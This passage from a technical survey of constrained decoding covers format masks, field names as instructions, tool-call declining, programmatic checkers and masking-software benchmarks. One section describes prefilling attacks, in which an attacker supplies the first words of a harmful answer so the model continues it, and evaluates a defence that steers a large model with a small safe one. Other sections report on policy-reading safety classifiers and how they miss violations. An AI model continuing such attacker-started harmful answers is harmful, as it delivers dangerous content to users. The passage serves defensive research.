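| SmolLM3-3B, before the JSON object | 53.6% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3-8B, before the JSON object | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |

Format masking never lowered average accuracy on this task or on a harder version with eight names. The mask usually changed nothing when a model already followed the format, but it could help greatly when the model didn't. Part of that gain came from strict scoring, because the researchers counted JSON inside a markdown fence as wrong and the mask removed the fences. Gemma's improvement on GSM8K, from 0 to 86.7 percent, is close to what Galeone and colleagues got for Gemma by rewriting the prompt.

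SmolLM3's results are the clearest evidence that the prompt causes most of the loss. The model scored 0.2 percent when the prompt required reasoning inside a JSON object, with or without the mask, and 53.6 percent when it could reason first. On the eight-name version, 97.6 percent of its unmasked JSON outputs parsed, but it still scored zero. A study that compared only its masked JSON with its free reasoning would have found a 53.4-point loss that masking did not cause.

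The four-letter limit helped for another reason. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters "o, y, a, a" but gave "oya" as its answer. With the mask, it couldn't stop after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa". In another, the mask turned "H E N E" into "hene". Such a limit gives the program extra information about the answer, so these gains aren't evidence that enforcing a format makes a model reason better.

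Tighter constraints can also lower accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues changed the answer field on GSM8K from a string to an integer, masked accuracy fell from 49.4 to 45.9 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell to 63.0 percent, probably a loss of about 10 points, since that model scored 73.2 percent in their main results. They report a starting point of 81.6 percent, but that matches their 7-billion-parameter model's score. Their published GSM8K prompt describes the answer as a string, so if they used it with the integer field, the mask contradicted the instructions.

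Nguyen and colleagues tested such a contradiction by asking models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative" while using a mask that permitted only other words, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Critical". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 83.4 percent, and three other models lost between 5.6 and 8.8 points. With a mask that permitted the requested labels, accuracy stayed the same or rose by 0.2 points.

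### A result that blames the mask

Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they compared prompting with masking on MATH-500. Asking for JSON in the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 71.4 to 71.2 percent, but adding the mask lowered it to 43.6 percent. Across six models, the mask lowered accuracy by between 9 and 28 points more than the prompt alone did.

These figures seem to mix two ways of scoring. The masked results are identical to the strict scores elsewhere in the paper, which require a valid JSON object as well as the right answer. By the strict score, the same model reached 40.4 percent with the prompt alone, slightly less than with the mask. The two methods differed by at most 3.4 points for any of the six models. For an application that needs valid JSON, masking therefore caused almost no loss of accuracy.

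Invalid objects can't explain the whole gap, though. In another run on the same problems, 98 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's masked outputs were valid, so ignoring validity would add at most about 2 points to its score. The rest could be a real loss of accuracy or a difference in how the scoring programs recognised correct answers. *The Format Tax* found that fixed matching rules systematically missed correct MATH-500 answers written in different markup, and used a language model to compare the answers instead. The size of the mask's effect in Reddy and colleagues' experiment remains uncertain because they didn't use the same scoring method in every condition.

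### The calendar experiment

*The Constraint Tax* reports a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calls to a calendar tool, each with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. The share of correct calls was 91.5 percent without a mask and 48.0 percent with one. Every object had a valid format in both conditions, so format repair can't explain the difference.

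All 104 incorrect calls made with masking had the wrong duration, and two of them also had the wrong topic. One request was for a 30-minute meeting, but the object gave a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would have booked the longer meeting without reporting an error.

The mask alone is unlikely to have changed the score. If both runs used the same prompt and greedy decoding, a mask that allowed every object fitting the schema would have left all 200 valid outputs unchanged, and the score would have stayed at 91.5 percent.

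The explanation would fail even with random sampling. The model produced no invalid outputs in 200 attempts, so its true rate of invalid outputs is probably below 1.5 percent. A mask that removed only those outputs could redirect at most that share of the probability, and by the no-harm theorem, it would take none from correct objects.

Something else must therefore have differed between the two runs, and the paper doesn't report what. The published prompt specifies JSON and includes the tool's name, but doesn't list the argument fields. The model is very unlikely to have produced names such as `duration_minutes` correctly 200 times in a row without being given them, so the unmasked run probably used a fuller prompt. If the masked run lacked those extra instructions, that could explain some or all of the loss.

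The mask may also have been stricter than the schema. JSON allows fields in any order and optional spaces between them, but many masking programs enforce a fixed order, and some also fix the spacing. Either restriction could force the model to write the duration after text it would not have chosen. The paper doesn't report the outputs' field order or spacing, or the sampling settings, and doesn't test these possibilities separately.

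A developer who sees a similar drop can check whether the mask is stricter than the schema by running the valid unmasked outputs through the masking program. If the program permits every token, the prompt or the settings probably caused the drop. If it rejects any, the first rejected token in an output shows where the mask is too strict.

### Field names as instructions

Even a mask that enforces the right structure adds words to the text, such as field names. The model writes each field's value after its name, so the name becomes part of the context for the value. Le (2026) measured this effect on seven models in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*.

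The JSON object had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Le named the reasoning field either `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The long name could appear in the prompt's description of the schema, in the mask, or in both. Every condition used a mask, and the field types and order stayed the same.

| Model on GSM8K | `steps` in both | Long name in the mask only | Long name in the prompt only | Long name in both |
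|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27% | 89.08% | 84.15% | 88.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38% | 69.83% | 77.03% | 76.72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50% | 48.45% | 63.46% | 68.46% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.40% | 15.39% | 13.65% | 23.73% |

Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy varied by 20 points even though the structure stayed the same. It was least accurate when the prompt used one name and the mask forced another, and most accurate when both used the long name. Qwen2.5-7B was most accurate when only the mask used the long name.

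On MATH-500, most differences were too small to distinguish from chance. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which scored 41.8 percent with `steps`, 24.0 percent with the long name only in the mask, and 47.4 percent with the long name in both places. Developers should therefore use the same field names in the prompt and the mask unless a test shows that another arrangement works better. Researchers comparing masked and unmasked outputs also need to keep the names the same.

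### What a mask cannot add

A mask can correct a value's type without any information about what the value should be. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including filling in forms, extracting data and calling functions. Without a mask, the models produced valid objects on 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either of two masking programs, all five models did so on all 14.

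Some of these repairs also corrected the content. When extracting data from a receipt, two models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98" in quotation marks, but the schema required numbers. The mask forced them to write numbers, and the amounts were right. With the better of the two programs, Llama-3.2-1B's average content score across the tasks rose from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. That was higher than the larger Llama-3.2-3B's unmasked score of 0.78, but the larger model also rose to 0.99 when masked.

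The mask didn't help when a model left out part of the task. One request required a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function, with or without a mask. The schema allowed a list with a single call, so the incomplete output was valid. A stricter schema could have required one call to each function, but the developer would have had to know in advance that this request needed both.

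Requiring the second call wouldn't have ensured that it was useful. On the same task, the masked Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls with all their parameters and got full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Chavan's percentages are imprecise because they come from only 14 tasks, with one output per task in each condition. His examples are more informative because they show which errors a mask can prevent. A mask can rule out a price in the wrong format, but it can't rule out an email with nothing in it or a valid list that is missing a call.

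### Declining to call a tool

Sometimes the right decision is to call no tool. The tool-renaming study described earlier found that a mask could make a model worse at this decision, even when the mask permitted the answer "None". *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) examined the problem in more detail by testing three Qwen3 models on 200 user requests in English and Korean. Each request appeared twice, once with ten tools that included a suitable one and once with ten unsuitable tools.

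A mask that permits only a tool's name or "None" also stops the model from explaining its choice. Lee therefore tested three conditions with the same prompt: a free answer of up to 256 tokens, a free answer that stopped after the first line, and a masked answer. The table compares the masked answers with the long free answers.

| Model and language | Change in correctly declining | Change in choosing the right tool |
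|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | −29.5 points | +17.0 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Korean | −0.5 points | +20.0 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | −26.5 points | +11.2 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | −24.5 points | +10.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, English | −8.8 points | +59.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Korean | +1.5 points | +62.7 points |

Masking made all three models better at choosing a tool, but usually worse at declining to use one. The average gain was 7.7 points in this test, where half of the requests needed a tool. Masking could make a service worse overall if most of its requests need no tool.

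Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy at declining in Korean changed little overall because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Stopping after the first line lowered it by 20.0 points, and the mask then raised it by 19.5. Stopping after one line also produced most of the 4-billion-parameter model's large gain in choosing tools. In English, it added 53.7 points, while the mask added only 5.9. The scoring rules may explain this, since an answer that named more than one tool counted as wrong, and a long explanation can mention several.

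Janghoon Lee also looked at 698 cases in which the mask turned a wrong answer into a correct "None". In 545 of them, the model's unmasked output contained no readable answer. He concludes that the mask mainly made outputs readable and didn't improve the models' judgement.

The mask did most harm when it blocked what the model was about to write. When forbidden tokens had less than about 48 percent of the probability for the first token, their share didn't predict whether the mask would stop the model from correctly declining to choose a tool. Above that level, the harm rose steeply. A model that would normally start with a sentence such as "There is no suitable tool" has to choose immediately between ten names and "None", and may pick a name. Lee had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation on other models.

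Janghoon Lee describes a June 2026 study by Li, Zhang and Lv in which a JSON mask stopped open-weight models from calling tools. Qwen models start a tool call with a marker that begins with an angle bracket, and the mask forbade that character everywhere. Every open-weight model in the study went from always calling a tool to never calling one, and fine-tuning didn't fix it. If a system uses tools, its mask has to permit both the tool-call format and the ordinary answer format.

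### Reasoning first and masking the answer

Several of these problems shrink if the model reasons without a mask and the program enforces the format only on the final answer. Developers can do this in two calls, the first to answer the question with no mention of JSON and the second to convert the answer to the required format.

*The Format Tax* tested two calls on its six open-weight models. Two calls significantly improved accuracy over a single structured answer in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and lowered it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points. Letting the model write hidden reasoning before a structured answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations, with an average gain of 9.2 points, but lowered it in 11. Adding examples or a schema description to the prompt left most of the accuracy loss in place.

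The same approach also helped with writing. When Qwen3-32B wrote directly in LaTeX, its text scored 6.8 points lower than its free-form text, as rated by a language model. Writing freely and then converting the result reduced the loss to 0.5 points. Qwen3-8B's loss fell from 13.7 points to 6.1. Hidden reasoning didn't reliably help with these tasks.

Reddy and colleagues call their version draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes an unmasked draft, then generates the final object under a mask with the draft in its context. After the draft, the model is more likely to start with a brace than with "Ok" or "The", so the mask removes less probability. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average permitted mass per token rose from 0.46 to 0.82. The table gives the share of GSM8K outputs that were both valid and correct.

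| Model | Prompt only | Masking | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5% | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.3% | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.1% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.1% | 86.4% | 95.2% |

The object in this test had a field for reasoning steps, so the masked models could work through the problem before answering, but they still did better with an unconstrained draft. Extra tokens explain only part of the gain. In a test on MATH-500 that gave each method the same total budget of 900 tokens, the draft raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 6.4 to 15.8 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 28.6 to 32.2 percent.

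A service can also combine models of different sizes. Reddy and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write drafts and a 1.5-billion-parameter model convert them. On GSM8K, this pair did better than a single masked 14-billion-parameter model. When the researchers generated several drafts and chose the most common answer, accuracy across six models rose from 78 percent with one draft to 83 percent with thirteen. Voting among thirteen masked answers reached only 73 percent.

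Converting a draft into the final object can introduce errors. On MATH-500, the four models tested converted between 73 and 84 percent of correct drafts into correct final objects, and almost never produced a right answer from a wrong draft. An application that uses two calls should therefore compare the final answer with the draft, at least on a sample of requests.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one call. The model reasons freely until it produces its end token. The program then turns on the mask instead of stopping, and the model writes a short JSON object. This added fewer than 15 tokens to each output, whereas a separate conversion call nearly doubled the number of tokens. On the four-name task, Llama 3-8B scored 71.0 percent with this method and 2.0 percent when it reasoned inside a masked JSON object. The benefit was smaller for stronger models, and Qwen3-8B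 scored slightly lower, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.6.

In one experiment by Reddy and colleagues, accuracy still fell when the mask applied only to the final answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 63.2 percent on MATH-500 with unstructured answers and 51.2 percent when a mask enforced the format after its reasoning. It scored 62.6 percent when a second model converted its drafts to the format. Because the experiment changed the answer format and added the mask at the same time, the drop doesn't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' finding that masking did no harm when the format stayed the same.

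The evidence from *The Constraint Tax* is weaker. In a small test of four models, 40.7 percent of outputs were correct and valid when the models reasoned first and formatted afterwards, compared with 26.8 percent when masking restricted the output to an object containing only an answer. The paper also reports 91.5 percent for delayed formatting on the calendar task, but this figure comes from reformatting the outputs of the unmasked run, which were already valid, so reformatting couldn't have changed the score.

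## Experiments on constraints that no grammar can express

A grammar can make a database query well formed, but it can't determine whether the query answers the question. It also can't determine whether a program works, a sentence sounds natural or a reply helps someone commit a crime. Enforcing such constraints requires a checker that runs code, analyses sentences or judges meaning. This checker is often too slow to test every token in the vocabulary, and it can be wrong.

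### Checking programs as the model writes them

Loula and colleagues tested sequential Monte Carlo on four tasks, each with a slow check that can also run on unfinished text:

- The model states the goal of a block-stacking plan in a formal language, and the check simulates the plan to see whether it reaches that goal.
- The model writes a drug-like molecule in a chemical notation, and a chemistry program checks whether the molecule is valid so far.
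- The model writes Python code for data analysis, and the check runs the finished lines on a test case and looks for errors.
- The model writes an SQL query, and the check looks up whether each column belongs to the tables in the query.

The table compares seven methods. Those that weight or choose between outputs used ten outputs. Scores are the percentage of correct outputs, except for molecules, which are scored by average drug-likeness out of 100.

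| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data analysis | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 6.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
| Masking | 8.6 | 18.9 | – | 55.9 |
| Masking and weights | 8.3 | 22.8 | – | 59.7 |
| Masking, weights and copying | 40.1 | 20.5 | – | 59.6 |
| Masking and slow check | 28.9 | 39.2 | – | 58.1 |
| Masking, weights and slow check | 25.7 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 61.8 |
| Masking, weights, slow check and copying | 41.9 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

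The data analysis task had no mask, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 already wrote grammatical Python. The other tasks used Llama 3.1-8B.

Masking alone added 2 to 6 points. Adding the slow check to masking raised the scores for planning goals and molecules by about 20 points each, but the SQL score by only 2. Weights helped most on SQL. Resampling, which copies and drops partial outputs, then added 16 points on planning goals, 17 on molecules and 6 on data analysis, but almost nothing on SQL.

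The gain from each part depends on which other parts are present. On planning goals, copying worked nearly as well without the simulation as with it. On molecules, copying helped only when the chemistry program contributed to the weights.

The slow checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because many of them run only at the end of a statement or clause. The checks don't catch every error. The Python check catches crashes but not wrong answers, and the full method solved only 40.7 percent of the data analysis problems.

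### Testing only the likely tokens

Some rules have no fast part that a mask could enforce. For these, Lipkin and colleagues draw tokens one at a time and test each, as described earlier. If $p_v$ is the probability of a forbidden token $v$ and $m$ is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the average number of forbidden tokens drawn before the first permitted one is

$$\sum_{v\ \text{forbidden}}\frac{p_v}{p_v+m}$$

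A forbidden token adds much to this sum only if its probability is comparable to $m$ or larger. Suppose the permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.6, one forbidden token has 0.3, and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1. The program then draws 0.5 forbidden tokens on average before it finds a permitted one. Including the second round of draws, which is used to estimate the weight, it makes about 2.9 tests on average, while a full mask would need more than 100,000.

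The algorithm usually tested two or three tokens per step. It needed more when the rule conflicted with what the model was likely to write, so it ran faster with models that already tended to follow the rule.

Lipkin and colleagues could run full masking on only one of their five tasks, the one that used text patterns with unlimited nesting and conditions. On that task, full masking took 6.91 seconds per output, and the new algorithm took 0.13 seconds with about the same accuracy. The table shows the new algorithm's scores on all five tasks, with molecules again scored for drug-likeness.

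| Task | No constraint | Token tests only | Token tests and weights, five partial outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 53.0 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| JSON that fits a schema | 68.3 | 78.1 | 90.3 |
| Planning goals | 3.2 | 18.0 | 52.8 |
| Molecules | 15.0 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Text patterns | 57.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 |

Weights made no real difference for molecules and text patterns, where the checker could determine exactly whether a valid ending still existed. The JSON checker detected some violations only after the model had written more text, so it helped to keep several partial outputs and drop those that had no valid continuation. This raised the time per JSON output from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds.

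### Required wording that reads naturally

A grammar can require a text to contain certain phrases and have 25 to 30 words, but it can't require the result to make sense. Zhang and colleagues show this with sentences that must end with "in the park". With only a mask, the model wrote unrelated text and then added the phrase. Ctrl-G, guided by its hidden Markov model, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

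They also tested Ctrl-G on 800 story passages, asking models to continue a passage or fill a gap in the middle. Most requests required one to three phrases, a word count or both. Human raters scored the text from 1 to 5 without seeing the rules. The table covers the requests with rules, and an output counts as usable if it follows them and its average rating is above 3.

| Model | Usable continuations | Usable insertions |
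|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B, prompt only | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 56% | 24% |
| TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 92% | 79% |

Ctrl-G followed the rules every time. GPT-4's continuations were rated slightly higher on average (4.40 compared with 4.08), but only 57 percent of them followed the rules. These results are from 2024, and current models may follow such rules more often. The TULU2 model behind Ctrl-G was also fine-tuned on 3,000 examples of story continuation.

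Another test compared Ctrl-G more directly with task-specific training. Both methods used GPT2-small to fill in missing parts of short stories, but Ctrl-G's model had not been trained on that task. With 13 percent of the text missing, their BLEU scores were about the same (85.4 for Ctrl-G and 85.2 for the trained model). With 40 percent missing, Ctrl-G scored 57.2 and the trained model 53.8. The trained model was trained on stories with about 15 percent missing, which may explain why it fell behind when much more was missing.

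### Sentence structure and learner grammar

*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) uses a complete sentence structure, without the words, as the constraint. One structure requires "there", a verb, an adverb, an article and a noun, in that order. Given this structure, GPT-4 wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which has an extra adjective.

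Each sentence received an F1 score from 0 to 100 for how much of the required structure it matched. GPT-4 scored 47 with instructions alone and 53 with five examples. It scored only 70 even when the prompt contained a sentence with exactly the right structure, which it could have copied.

Sequential Monte Carlo raised the much smaller GPT2-large from 12 to about 93, using weights from a trained tagger that predicts each word's place in the sentence structure. With the tagger alone, GPT2-large reached only 28, even with 20 partial sentences drawn from the ordinary model. It reached 93 with six partial sentences when a second, simple model also proposed words that suited the required parts of speech, but the sentences were less varied because the simple model had a limited vocabulary.

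*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary programs as checkers to make a conversation tutor use a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". While the model writes, a quick check looks for the word "enjoy". Once the sentence is finished, a slower program analyses it to confirm that an "-ing" verb depends on "enjoy", which rules out phrases such as "enjoy something".

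A half-billion-parameter model used the right construction 98 percent of the time with a detailed prompt and eight partial outputs, up from 58 percent with one partial output. The best earlier result was 96 percent, from a model 140 times larger.

In a second experiment, Llama 3.1-8B had to include up to six constructions in one reply. The experiment repeated the test from a 2025 study by Glandorf and colleagues, who had tried fine-tuning and guide models trained separately for each construction.

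| Method | One construction | Six constructions | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70.6% | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0% | 44.7% | 56.2% |
| Trained guide models | 81.6% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning and guide models | 86.5% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Weighted sampling, 8 partial outputs | 82.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| Weighted sampling, 32 partial outputs | 86.6% | 68.2% | 78.1% |

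Weighted sampling required no further training of the model and did better on average than fine-tuning. Its replies were rated lower for relevance and richness of content than those of the prompted model in the 2025 study. However, most of this gap was already present with a single partial output, so it probably came from differences in setup.

For this experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote the checkers and tested them by steering the smaller model with them. The researchers revised the programs for 8 of the 29 constructions by hand. They then had GPT-5.4 write checkers for all 1,222 skills in a standard list of English grammar, and only four of these checkers were unusable. Steered by these programs, Llama used the right construction in 89 percent of replies at the easiest level and 75 percent at the hardest. GPT-5.4 scored about 95 percent at both levels when it wrote the replies itself. If a service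 can afford to use the larger model for every reply, prompting alone may therefore work better than steering a small model with lightly corrected checkers.

### Steering a large model with a small safe one

To enforce safety rules, a developer can train a small model to refuse harmful requests and use it to guide a large one. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested this in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) against prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. Many models refuse only in the first words of an answer, so they continue a harmful answer once the attacker has written its opening.

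As in speculative decoding, the small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. The program then combines the two models' probabilities for each candidate token $v$:

$$F(v)=P_{\text{large}}(v)+\alpha\,\big(P_{\text{small}}(v)-P_{\text{large}}(v)\big)$$

Suppose the large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the small model gives them 0.05 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the scores are 0.575 and 0.34, and greedy decoding picks "Sure". With $\alpha = 0.8$, they are 0.20 and 0.74, and it picks "Sorry".

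Using a high $\alpha$ for every request would make the large model nearly as weak at mathematics as the small one. The program therefore measures how often the combined model accepts the small model's drafts. This acceptance rate is usually high on harmless requests, so the program uses the lower $\alpha$ and mostly considers tokens that both models rank highly. When the rate drops, it switches to the higher $\alpha$ and considers the top tokens of either model, so a refusal remains possible even if the large model ranks it low.

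The table shows results for Llama2-7b. The attacks supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer.

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Original model steered by the small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers under attack | 34.2% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Harmless but sensitive requests refused | 20.0% | 29.6% | 20.8% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 15.9% | 11.6% | 13.7% |

Steering was almost as safe as fine-tuning the large model and had less effect on harmless requests. For Vicuna, a less secure model, 10.3 percent of answers were harmful with steering, compared with 26.7 percent with fine-tuning. Steering also reduced the time per token by 8 to 29 percent, because the large model could accept several drafted tokens at once.

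Steering still lowered the mathematics score of the larger Llama2-13b from 32.3 to 26.5 percent. The main tests used models from 2023. The method requires the two models to share a vocabulary, and it doesn't check the finished answer. It makes harmful answers less likely, but it can't guarantee that none get through.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

A classifier can check the finished answer instead. Older safety classifiers learn a fixed list of harms, so adding a rule requires retraining. Newer ones, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, take the rules as part of their input. OpenAI trained this pair of open models to apply whatever policy a developer supplies.

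OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies to each text at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3 percent of the texts, compared with 32.5 percent for the model it was built from. This is a strict measure. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that got each policy right 92.6 percent of the time would also score 46.3 percent.

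OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow to check everything on a platform. The company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own similar model checks.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such classifiers on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The policies had between 16 and 33 rules on average. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

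| Kind of policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| The same kinds of rules in invented terms | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The smaller model handled exceptions and conditions much better when it checked one rule at a time, along with the parts of the policy relevant to that rule. But this takes one call per rule, or about 29 per conversation for these policies. The models often reacted to keywords. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes flagged a chatbot for endorsing a statement that the chatbot had only quoted or denied. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark, because other language models decided the correct answers by majority vote, and human experts agreed with just over 90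 percent of a sample of those answers.

Many services only need to know whether an output breaks any rule. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) tested this simpler decision on records of AI agents' actions and on DynaBench, an existing set of conversations with custom rules. On DynaBench, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has fixed categories of harm, missed 98 percent of violations. DynaGuard-8B, which reads the rules, missed 31 percent and wrongly flagged about 9 percent of acceptable conversations. On the agent records, DynaGuard-8B missed 27 percent of violations and wrongly flagged about 45 percent of acceptable records.

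Feng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model classified 89.3 percent of the agent records correctly, but 71.8 percent of the DynaBench conversations. DynaGuard-8B scored 64.1 percent on the agent records and 80.1 percent on DynaBench. Each classifier did better on the benchmark its own developers built, so a published error rate may not hold for another company's policy.

A classifier can also receive a policy without relying on it much. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy, so the right verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict correctly in only 36 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64 percent, and in 82 percent when it reasoned before answering. Developers who want to change rules without retraining should therefore test whether the verdicts change when the policy does.

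Lower error rates are possible on a narrow task. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that screens prompts for coding assistants. In a test on 927 prompts, it missed 13 violations (about 3.5 percent of them) and wrongly flagged 17 acceptable prompts (about 3.0 percent). Its accuracy was 96.8 percent with a policy in ordinary language, 90.7 percent with the same policy as a JSON rubric, and 64.6 percent with a one-line instruction. Only 89.9 percent of its verdicts were valid JSON, the required format, and the software recovered the rest with a more lenient parser.

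### What still needs training

Most of these methods leave the large model's weights alone, but several depend on another trained model.

| Method | Trained component | Work for a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sampling with a program as the checker | None specific to the task | Write a new program |
| Ctrl-G | Hidden Markov model, trained once for each main model | Write a new automaton |
| Sentence structure control | Taggers and a word model, trained once for each main model or shared between models | Supply a new structure |
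| Guide models for learner grammar | One classifier for each construction | Train another classifier |
| Safety steering | Small model trained for one safety property | Train the small model again |
| Policy-reading classifier | One model for many policies | Edit and test the policy |

The amount of training varies widely. For the story experiment, Ctrl-G's hidden Markov model learned from 5 million text samples from the main model. The small model for safety steering has 1.1 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues used it with three larger models.

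### When the checker is wrong

If a checker makes mistakes, its errors determine which violations reach the user. Let $v$ be the share of the model's outputs that break the rule, $m$ the share of violations that the checker misses, and $f$ the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly rejects. If the program retries until an output passes, and each attempt is independent, the share of delivered outputs that break the rule is

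$$\frac{v\,m}{v\,m+(1-v)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a health service uses a checker that misses 2 percent of messages containing a diagnosis and wrongly rejects 3 percent of acceptable ones.

| Model's outputs that break the rule | Delivered outputs that break the rule | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 0.23% | 1.14 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 15.7% | 8.7 |
| 99% | 67.1% | 33.9 |

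At a violation rate of 10 percent, about 2,300 of every million delivered messages would contain a diagnosis. At a violation rate of 99 percent, most delivered messages would break the rule, even though the checker catches 98 percent of violations. The service can reduce this harm by limiting the number of attempts. With a maximum of three, about 6 percent of requests with a 99 percent violation rate would get a message with a diagnosis, and 91 percent would get no message and could go to a person instead.

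A better sampling algorithm doesn't lower these shares. Sequential Monte Carlo with this checker approaches the model's distribution restricted to the outputs it accepts, which include the violations the checker misses.

The calculation also assumes that the checker misses violations at random. If it always misses a certain kind, such as a diagnosis phrased as a question, retrying removes the other violations but not that kind. Measured rates are uncertain too. PolicyGuard missed 13 of roughly 370 violations, which is compatible with a true miss rate between about 2 and 6 percent.

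Developers can reduce delivered violations by improving the checker or by making the model break the rule less often. In the prefilling test, safety steering cut Llama2-7b's harmful answers from 34.2 to 5.8 percent. If each version also used the health service's checker, and attempts were independent, about 1.1 percent of delivered answers would be harmful without steering and about 0.13 percent with it.

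## Benchmarks of masking software and evidence from deployed services

Masking software, like a checker, can misapply a rule. It guarantees that output follows a schema only if it translates the whole schema into masks, and many JSON Schema features are hard to translate. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collects 9,558 real schemas to measure how much of them current software enforces. The schemas include function definitions, files from GitHub and configuration files for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. The paper tests four open-source programs (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the masking built into OpenAI's and Google's services.

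### Accepted schemas and enforced schemas

A program may accept a schema, meaning that it processes the schema without an error, but still ignore some of the schema's rules. Geng and colleagues therefore define three kinds of coverage. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the program accepts. Empirical coverage is the share for which the masked output was also valid. True coverage is the share for which the mask permits every valid object and blocks every invalid one. No test can measure true coverage directly, because most schemas have infinitely many possible objects.

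To measure the first two, the researchers had Llama-3.2-1B write one object per schema with greedy decoding. Each program had 40 seconds to prepare the schema and another 40 to produce the object. The table gives the share of schemas accepted and then the share that led to a valid object. Medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields, and hard ones have 100 to 500.

| System | Function definitions | Medium GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
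|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | – / 90% | – / 38% | – / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 79% / 69% | 60% / 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% / 95% | 77% / 57% | 61% / 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 79% / 52% | 69% / 28% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 72% / 29% | 47% / 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 13% / 12% | 9% / 9% |

XGrammar accepted 79 percent of the medium schemas but failed to produce a valid object for about a third of those. OpenAI accepted few schemas but enforced nearly all of them. It used its own models, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. Google's Gemini accepted 86 percent of the function definitions, 8 percent of the easy GitHub schemas and less than 1 percent of each of the other collections.

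Outlines did worse than no mask on the larger schemas, mainly because it timed out. It could take between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process lists of permitted values and limits on list length.

A single valid output doesn't prove the mask is correct, since the model may have followed a rule that the mask ignored. Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs each schema with examples of valid and invalid objects. They split each object into tokens and checked whether the mask permitted each token in turn. For each kind of failure, the table gives the number of schema feature categories, out of 43, in which it occurred at least once.

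| Program | Rejected a schema | Blocked a valid object | Permitted an invalid object | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
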